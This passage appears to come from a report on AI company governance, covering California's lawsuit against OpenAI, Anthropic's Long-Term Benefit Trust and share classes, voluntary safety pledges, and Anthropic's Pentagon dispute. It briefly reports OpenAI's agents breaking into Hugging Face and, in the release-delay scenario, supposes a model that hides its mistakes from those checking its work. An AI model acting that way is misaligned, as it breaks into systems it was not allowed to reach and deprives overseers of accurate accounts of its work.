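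OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. OpenAI had also urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on AI developers' safety rules.

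Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. Eighty incidents and two defendants would come to at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But Californian courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person deceived. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled ten million people, the maximum for two defendants would be $50 billion.

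A large penalty would also hurt the charity that the attorney general is supposed to protect. The Foundation, itself a defendant, owns about a quarter of the company, so a $1 billion penalty on the company alone would reduce the value of its stake by roughly $250 million. An order requiring more secure tests, with inspectors to check them, would cost the Foundation much less and might do more for the public.

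Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

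## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, gave the power to choose most of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. It never held a charity's assets, so no attorney general has a duty to protect its mission, whereas California's and Delaware's have a duty to protect OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore had to write its own commitment and decide who could enforce it.

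Anthropic's stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that mission against the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors have incentives to favour stockholders, who normally elect them, can remove them and can hold them legally accountable. Companies also often pay directors in shares. The trust reduces stockholders' control over elections by letting people with no shares elect most of the board.

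### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary private trust, trustees look after property for somebody else, such as a child who will inherit at 25. If they waste it, the child can sue. English judges held in the early nineteenth century that a private trust must have a beneficiary, because a court cannot supervise trustees if nobody has the right to complain about them. They made an exception for charities, where the attorney general could complain instead.

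Delaware has since relaxed the rule by statute. A purpose trust there needs no beneficiaries, and the document that creates it can name who may enforce it. The company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough may enforce Anthropic's trust, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023). The three lawyers helped design the trust.

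Both enforcers have much more reason to sue trustees for giving up too much profit than for letting the company cut corners. If the trustees kept re-electing directors who approved every release without reading the test results, Anthropic's managers would have no complaint and most stockholders would be richer. A stockholder who cared about the mission might object, but would need the required stake to sue. If that were 1%, it would cost $15 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before Anthropic's share offering.

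A lawsuit against the directors would be much cheaper to start. Delaware lets stockholders with 2% of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance the required interests, and once the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore meant that a small nonprofit could afford enough shares to sue. Winning would be hard. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that Anthropic's charter gives directors no specific instructions on how to weigh the mission against profit, whereas OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the mission on safety matters.

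The clothing company Patagonia also has a purpose trust. In 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting shares to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and all the nonvoting shares to a nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective. If the trustees refused to make a profitable jacket because its coating polluted rivers, the nonprofit would receive less money, but no outside investor would lose anything or could vote against the decision.

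Anthropic could not copy this, because it needed investors. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that laws did not yet constrain the companies building it, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led commercially. A purpose trust suited these beliefs because it can have a mixed purpose. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, which no charity could do for the benefit of private investors.

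### Class T stock and the trustees

The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect directors but gives it no claim on Anthropic's profits. The shares resemble the golden share in U.S. Steel, except that they give the trust influence through its choice of directors and carry no veto.

Under the 2023 design, the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each step would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Because the steps were linked to fundraising, the trust would gain power as investors put in more money and had more reason to press for profit. Texas's well bonds, by contrast, stayed the same size. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven directors and raised the number elected by the trust to four.

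Five trustees run the trust, and a Delaware trust institution handles narrow administrative tasks that keep it under Delaware law. Anthropic picked the first five. Since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so that trustees regularly have to satisfy their colleagues, who can drop a trustee for repeatedly asking awkward questions as easily as for neglecting the job.

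Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. When OpenAI's directors stopped believing their chief executive in 2023, they had no comparable source of information.

Anthropic must also notify the trustees before its board takes certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists two from the company's charter: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to talk to the directors they elected, or to replace them.

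### Who can change the arrangement

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree. This route closes when the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board, since they would then be agreeing with their own appointees.
- A supermajority of stockholders votes for the change, with or without the trustees' consent.

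The designers call the last route a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The required supermajority rises over time because the designers expected the need for a firm commitment to grow as AI became more powerful. The designers did not publish the percentages, and in May 2026 Fried and Reiter, who had reviewed Anthropic's charters from 2021 onwards, still described the threshold as unspecified.

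The exact share of votes needed to abolish the trust could decide whether it survives a serious dispute. Suppose stockholders with 30% of the votes support the trust and the other 70% want to abolish it. If abolition takes two thirds of the votes, the opponents can do it alone. If it takes 75%, they also need a sixth of the supporters' votes, and at 85% they need half.

Stockholders may never have to hold the vote, because trustees who expect to lose it have a reason to compromise first. To outsiders, the compromise would look like a free decision. The people who bear the financial cost of a commitment can also release the company from it, a weakness that led to the removal of OpenAI's profit caps. The supermajority requirement makes that release harder to obtain, especially when stockholders disagree.

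By October 2026 the charter no longer seemed to match the designers' description. They had written that the charter and the trust agreement could be amended in the same ways, but loops found nothing in the charter that let stockholders overrule the trust. The only clause for converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stockholder, so loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

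### After the share offering

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed that October, describes five main kinds of stock:

| Stock | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| Class F (one share) | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
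| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| Class A | The public and other investors | General matters, with the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors therefore cannot elect any of them if the founders vote together against them.

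The founders' share, Class F, carries however many votes are needed to reach 50.1% of the total. If all the other shares have 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic issues another billion voting shares, it gains about a billion more. At many technology companies, each founder's supervoting share instead has a fixed number of votes, often ten. Founders with small stakes need something like Class F to hold a majority of the votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

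Because of Class F stock, outside investors cannot reach the supermajority needed to override the trustees without the founders, if that vote counts general votes. Mowshowitz read the full filing and concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. The employees therefore decide the outcome when founders and trustees disagree, including over who should sit on the board.

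This could help or hurt the mission. Employees know more about Anthropic's models than any investor does, and many of them joined because they worry about AI. But they also own shares, which makes them "superstakeholders" like OpenAI's staff, and they have a formal vote as well.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F stock has disappeared, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms slow down a hostile bidder, who has to win elections in more than one year to replace most of a board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after this change, which would give power to trustees who might never have worked with the founders.

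Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the requirement for an independent nominations and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is a co-founder, the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister.

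### Stopping a profitable release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks. The model has passed the tests in the company's scaling policy (its safety framework), but the trustees read a report suggesting that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work. The trustees want to delay the release by three months. The managers think the existing safeguards are good enough and expect the delay to cost $6 billion. All the figures are invented.

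The trustees cannot vote on the release, and it is not clear that the managers have to put it to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for the managers to defer to the board on such questions. But a board has general authority over its company and can dismiss the chief executive, so a majority of directors could call a meeting and order the delay.

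The trust's majority is only one seat. If the other three directors all oppose the delay, the result depends on the trust's four:

| The trust's four seats | Vote on the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four directors support it | 4–3 | The model waits |
| One of the four opposes it | 3–4 | The release goes ahead |
| One seat is vacant, the rest support it | 3–3 | The chief executive breaks the tie |

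The charter in force in October 2026 gave the tie-break to the chief executive if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

The trust could remove one of its directors for refusing to support the delay, but removal alone would produce the tie in the bottom row, so the trustees would also need a replacement. Suppose they spend two days getting the test results and agreeing what to do, three days arranging a board meeting at which the board rejects the delay, and two weeks finding and vetting a new director. The new director would then have two days before the release to understand the problem and vote. Trustees who started looking only after the board's vote could easily be too late, but keeping a list of people ready to serve could cut the two weeks to one.

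The founders could not remove the new director alone, because their 50.1% does not cover the trust's seats. They would have to persuade employees to help them overrule the trust. If the delay cut Anthropic's value by 1%, an employee with $5 million of shares would lose $50,000 on paper. Many would accept that loss if they thought the trustees might be right. OpenAI's employees stood to lose far more when their board dismissed Sam Altman.

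The trustees would therefore have a fair chance of winning the employees' support if they asked for a short delay and gave their reasons. Trying to dismiss Dario Amodei would put far more of the employees' money at risk, and many of them might leave with him. The trustees have the same power over the board in both cases, but they could probably use it only to get the delay.

### The trustees' record

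The trust formed in June 2023 and chose its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in early 2026. According to an anonymous blog post, *The Trust*, directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when Narasimhan was appointed on 14 April 2026.

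The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with Dario Amodei able to break a tie. The seat was still empty in early October, when Anthropic was about to raise money from the public. Nothing suggests that the board split between the two groups, but for most of the time since the trust first gained a majority, its directors could not have won a contested vote without help from a director chosen by stockholders.

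Two of the trust's original five trustees left within a year. One was Paul Christiano, who went to work for the US government and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. By April 2026 only three of the five places were filled. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). They serve alongside Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

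One place was still open in October because Anthropic had hired the trustee who held it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January, when Anthropic described the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the company's leaders. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Even if he did both jobs well, his move may encourage later trustees to hope for a senior position at one of the world's most valuable companies. A trustee with that hope has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's managers, even without owning any of its shares. Anthropic could deal with this by promising not to employ trustees for some years after they leave.

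None of the four trustees serving in October was mainly an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic lists that field first among the kinds of expertise it wants. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, "not an AI safety body". The board's safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, has a similar mix of expertise. Narasimhan's experience running Novartis is useful preparation, since a drug company cannot sell a medicine until it has shown a regulator that the medicine is safe enough. Directors without technical training would still need advisers who do not report to the managers those directors are checking, and the trustees might be able to pay for some through their right to ask for resources.

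The trust does not appear to have opposed Anthropic's management in public. The trustees advise the company's leaders, mostly in private, on major decisions, particularly about the risks of AI. A manager might drop a risky plan because the trustees objected, or because the manager expected them to. The trust would then have worked, but outsiders would see no more than if the trustees had never objected to anything.

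### Doing too little or too much

The trust's designers call it "a kind of modest experiment" and defend the stockholders' override as part of that experiment. Trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody else, and the first group might turn out to be lazy or eccentric. The override lets investors step in if that happens, and without it they might have been slower to invest.

Fried and Reiter give this argument its fullest form. Most critics expect people who guard a company's mission to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but think the guardians may also do too much, hurting investors and the mission together. They cite two companies whose investors had no kill switch. The Ben & Jerry's dispute over the West Bank left the ice cream on sale there permanently, and OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded researchers after its board failed to remove Altman.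 (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

Two companies are a very small sample, and both cases can also be read as showing that the guardians had too little power to carry out a decision they were entitled to make. On that reading, a kill switch would have weakened them further. It might have prevented a public fight, but only by making them back down sooner.

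Fried and Reiter agree that the override makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little. Participants in an online discussion, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, worried that the arrangement might be ineffective by design. This was a serious possibility before the share offering, because nobody outside the company knew how large a majority the stockholders needed for an override. The founders' stock has since made an override by outside investors much less likely, but it doesn't protect a trustee who disagrees with the founders.

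Secrecy made all of this harder to judge. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the trust operated under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Besides the trust agreement, loops wanted to see a separate voting agreement that the trust seems to have signed, because it might require the trustees to choose directors in a particular way, though it might equally contain nothing of interest. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a safeguard whose terms they cannot read, which was also a problem with DeepMind's ethics board.

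Anthropic answered some of these questions in its prospectus four days later. Because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, Anthropic now has a strong financial reason to describe the trust's powers accurately, but no similar reason to make the trustees use them.

The founders' part in choosing the first trustees is harder to assess. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that it might help preserve Anthropic's mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Of the first five, only Shah was still serving in October 2026. The founders still have some influence, because the early trustees helped choose the later ones and the chief executive still has to be consulted. But a founder who wanted a compliant trust would now need the cooperation of people with long careers and reputations of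 their own, such as Bernanke.

Even a determined and independent trust controls only one company. Fried and Reiter warn that if one developer turns down a profitable opportunity for the sake of its mission, competitors without guardians will hurry to take it. Delaying a model by three months would protect few people if three rivals could already match it. The delay would do much more good if Anthropic were well ahead, but that is also when it would cost the stockholders most.

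## Public safety pledges by AI companies

AI companies make most of their safety promises to the public at large. A company can usually rewrite its own pledges, and nobody has a contract to sue on if it breaks them. The main security for these pledges is therefore the company's reputation, however much it stands to gain by breaking them.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

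In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

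The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but those that made no images or sound got full marks without doing anything. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The worst area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks.)

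The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. In other respects, the scoring was generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

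The scores on individual questions are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. The promises companies kept were mostly ones they had commercial reasons to keep anyway, so even a high score is weak evidence that the pledge changed what a company did.

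Sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that twelve companies had a framework by March 2026, about three fifths of the number that had signed. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It said the final version would take three months, but it took about six.

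The promise to stop is much harder to check because each company chooses its own thresholds, measures its own models against them, and can move a threshold it is about to cross.

### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new research team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

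OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, so the amount would not grow with its later use. Suppose it had 100 units in 2023, used 100 units in the first year of the pledge, and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 4,000 units over the four years, and the promised 20 units would be 0.5% of that total.

OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the computing power it was promised, according to Fortune, which reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. By then both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Few others could have reported the problem, because only insiders knew how OpenAI allocated its computing power, and its exit agreements discouraged former staff from speaking. OpenAI could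 still argue that its four-year pledge runs until July 2027 and that other safety research counts towards it.

Google's pledge on weapons was more clearly worded and, at first, had a better enforcer in the company's own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The staff had shown that they could harm the company if it broke its promise.

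Google deleted both promises in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all working with the American military or its contractors, so Google was giving up more and preventing less by staying out than it had before. Google had also dismissed dozens of employees the year before over protests against a contract with Israel's government, which probably made the remaining staff less willing to protest again. People who relied on the pledge were protected for seven years, then lost that protection without warning.

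### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The aim was to avoid a race in the final stages of development that would leave nobody time to be careful.

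Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 60% chance of winning the race and puts its own chance at 30%. If winning is worth $3 trillion, standing aside means giving up $900 billion in expected value, far more than the value of any goodwill OpenAI could plausibly lose by competing.

Reputation is also least able to enforce this promise, because OpenAI would have to keep it just before what could be the industry's last round of competition. If OpenAI kept racing and lost, it might have little business left for angry customers to take away, and if it won, few customers would boycott the only company with AGI.

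There is no outside enforcer either. The rival has no contract with OpenAI. An attorney general could cite the charter as evidence of what the nonprofit's mission requires, but the mission itself is much more general. OpenAI also decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify, so it can always conclude that none does.

OpenAI has never announced that the condition in its charter was met. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate to meet it, given its mission and the strength of its models. The closest thing to a test was in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Sam Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic, according to Sutskever's later testimony. No merger followed, and there is no sign that the directors were acting on the charter.

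A pledge to help the leading developer would be more credible as a contract among several developers, signed while each still thought it might be the leader and so might receive the help. The contract would name an outside panel to decide when the duty to help had taken effect. Competition authorities would have to permit the contract, and each signatory would have to let the panel see its unreleased models.

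### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need to filter the model's answers more strictly and better protect its weights from theft. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025 and said it could do so at reasonable cost.

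Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, changed what happens when the safeguards are not ready.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | A commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures | No promise to pause; regular reports on the risks and on why Anthropic is going ahead |
| Protecting weights from foreign governments | Required at a future level of capability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
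| A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements for two levels beyond current models | "Public goals" that are not "hard commitments" |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |

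Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower and more realistic studies did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

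Williams and Freund set out the underlying argument that if Anthropic paused and its competitors did not, less careful developers would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that a model had crossed a threshold, since noticing could oblige it to stop.

The most damaging criticism is that all of this was foreseeable. A pause was always going to be expensive, and in 2023 nobody could have counted on rivals to join in. A promise to stop that lapses when competitors keep going fails in the situation it was written for. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that another published report cannot. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

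Anthropic's pledge to pause had an exception from the start. A footnote in the first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception when it applied. Williams and Freund think this would have been worse, because it would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody would follow.

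That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it implies that the old one was not a credible commitment. It also does not address Anthropic's promise in Seoul, which was likewise to hold back a model whose risks it could not control. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy did strengthen one safeguard. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company's charter gives the trustees no veto over releases, but this requirement gives them something close to one when competition is most likely to distort the decision. However, the requirement is only part of the policy, which Anthropic can rewrite.

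### The Pentagon's demand

On the day Anthropic published version 3, Dario Amodei met with Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, about a different promise.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. The terms had always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

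In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal force, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, and cut it off from the department and anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Two days after the meeting, Amodei replied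 publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even non-military business. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under a procurement law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic.

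Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on almost every claim | 25 September 2026, for the government by 2–1 |
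| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, without a fair hearing or real evidence of a risk | Weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, and he had stayed within his powers |

The California judge noted that the government no longer claimed that Anthropic had secret access to models it had already delivered. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. The appeals court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both rulings can stand, because the department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the second law even though the wider punishment was illegal.

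The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. When it asked the appeals court for an urgent order in March, Anthropic said it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court refused the order in April and described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so investors evidently did not think the dispute would ruin it.

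On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

### Why one promise survived

Anthropic gave up one costly promise and kept another in the same week, which makes it tempting to look for the difference between them.

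The military limits were clearer than the commitment to pause. Hegseth wanted a signature by a fixed hour, and everyone would know whether he had got it. Anthropic's own scientists could not determine whether a model had become dangerous enough to require a pause. A vague promise is easier to abandon quietly, but Anthropic announced its new policy on its website, so fear of being seen to back down cannot fully explain its firmness with Hegseth.

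Anthropic may have kept its military limits but withdrawn its pause pledge because it expected different reactions. Refusing the Pentagon made Anthropic popular. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Withdrawing the pause pledge upset people who follow AI safety closely, a far smaller group than Claude's customers. But the support came after Anthropic refused, so it can help explain the refusal only if Anthropic expected it. The influence of Anthropic's own staff is harder to judge, since they could have objected to dropping either commitment. The company said that dropping the military limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", but it could have said the same about withdrawing the pause pledge.

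Rivals' conduct does not easily explain why Anthropic treated the two promises differently. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little because others would carry on. But Hegseth told it that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline, though it said its terms included similar limits. If a willing competitor makes a promise pointless, Anthropic's limits on the department's use of Claude were pointless too, unless Claude was much better suited to the work than the alternatives.

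How much a company would lose by keeping each promise depended heavily on its competitors. A company that turns away one customer can keep training better models for the rest, but a company that stops training falls behind its competitors for every customer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, arguing that developers "must coordinate to slow down". Altman said that OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a developer can stop by itself for a while after a serious enough scare.

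The size of the loss is the most persuasive of the four explanations. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's reported annual revenue of $14 billion at the time. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion. If an indefinite pause had cut that valuation by a quarter, the loss would have been $95 billion, far more than the lost contracts even on Anthropic's more pessimistic forecast.

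But Hegseth had threatened more than the contract, including a ban on business between Anthropic and defence contractors. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also work for the Pentagon, so the ban could have shut Anthropic down if he had enforced it in full. Amodei refused anyway. He may have expected the courts to stop the worst of it, as the California court eventually did. He may also have reasoned, like the trader in the law merchant model who refuses to pay a corrupt judge, that giving in to one threat would lead to another.

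These episodes cannot show which explanation is right. The same few people made both decisions, and under nearly any of the explanations, a clear promise that had a popular cause and required limited sacrifice would have been kept. Telling the explanations apart would require a vague promise that took little sacrifice to keep, or a clear one that was ruinous.

Anthropic withdrew the pause pledge before any model had triggered it, so nobody will know whether it would have paused. It kept the military limits in the sense that it refused to sign an agreement giving them up. That does not show whether the Pentagon had observed the limits beforehand, which Anthropic could not see, or whether Americans are now under less surveillance than if Anthropic had signed.

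### A delay that nobody required

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily paused part of its work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

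In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a general halt to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. The loss from a six-week delay is limited, unlike that from the open-ended pause in the old policy. This fits the idea that Anthropic accepts safety measures when it can roughly estimate its losses.

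How much Anthropic lost by this delay is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model how fast AI is likely to advance, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts.

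Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. This smaller-sounding measure impressed the same forecasters more than the training delay, which happens only once, because the wait recurs with every model. They estimate that keeping it up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. However, Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who thinks developers should stop altogether, wrote that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

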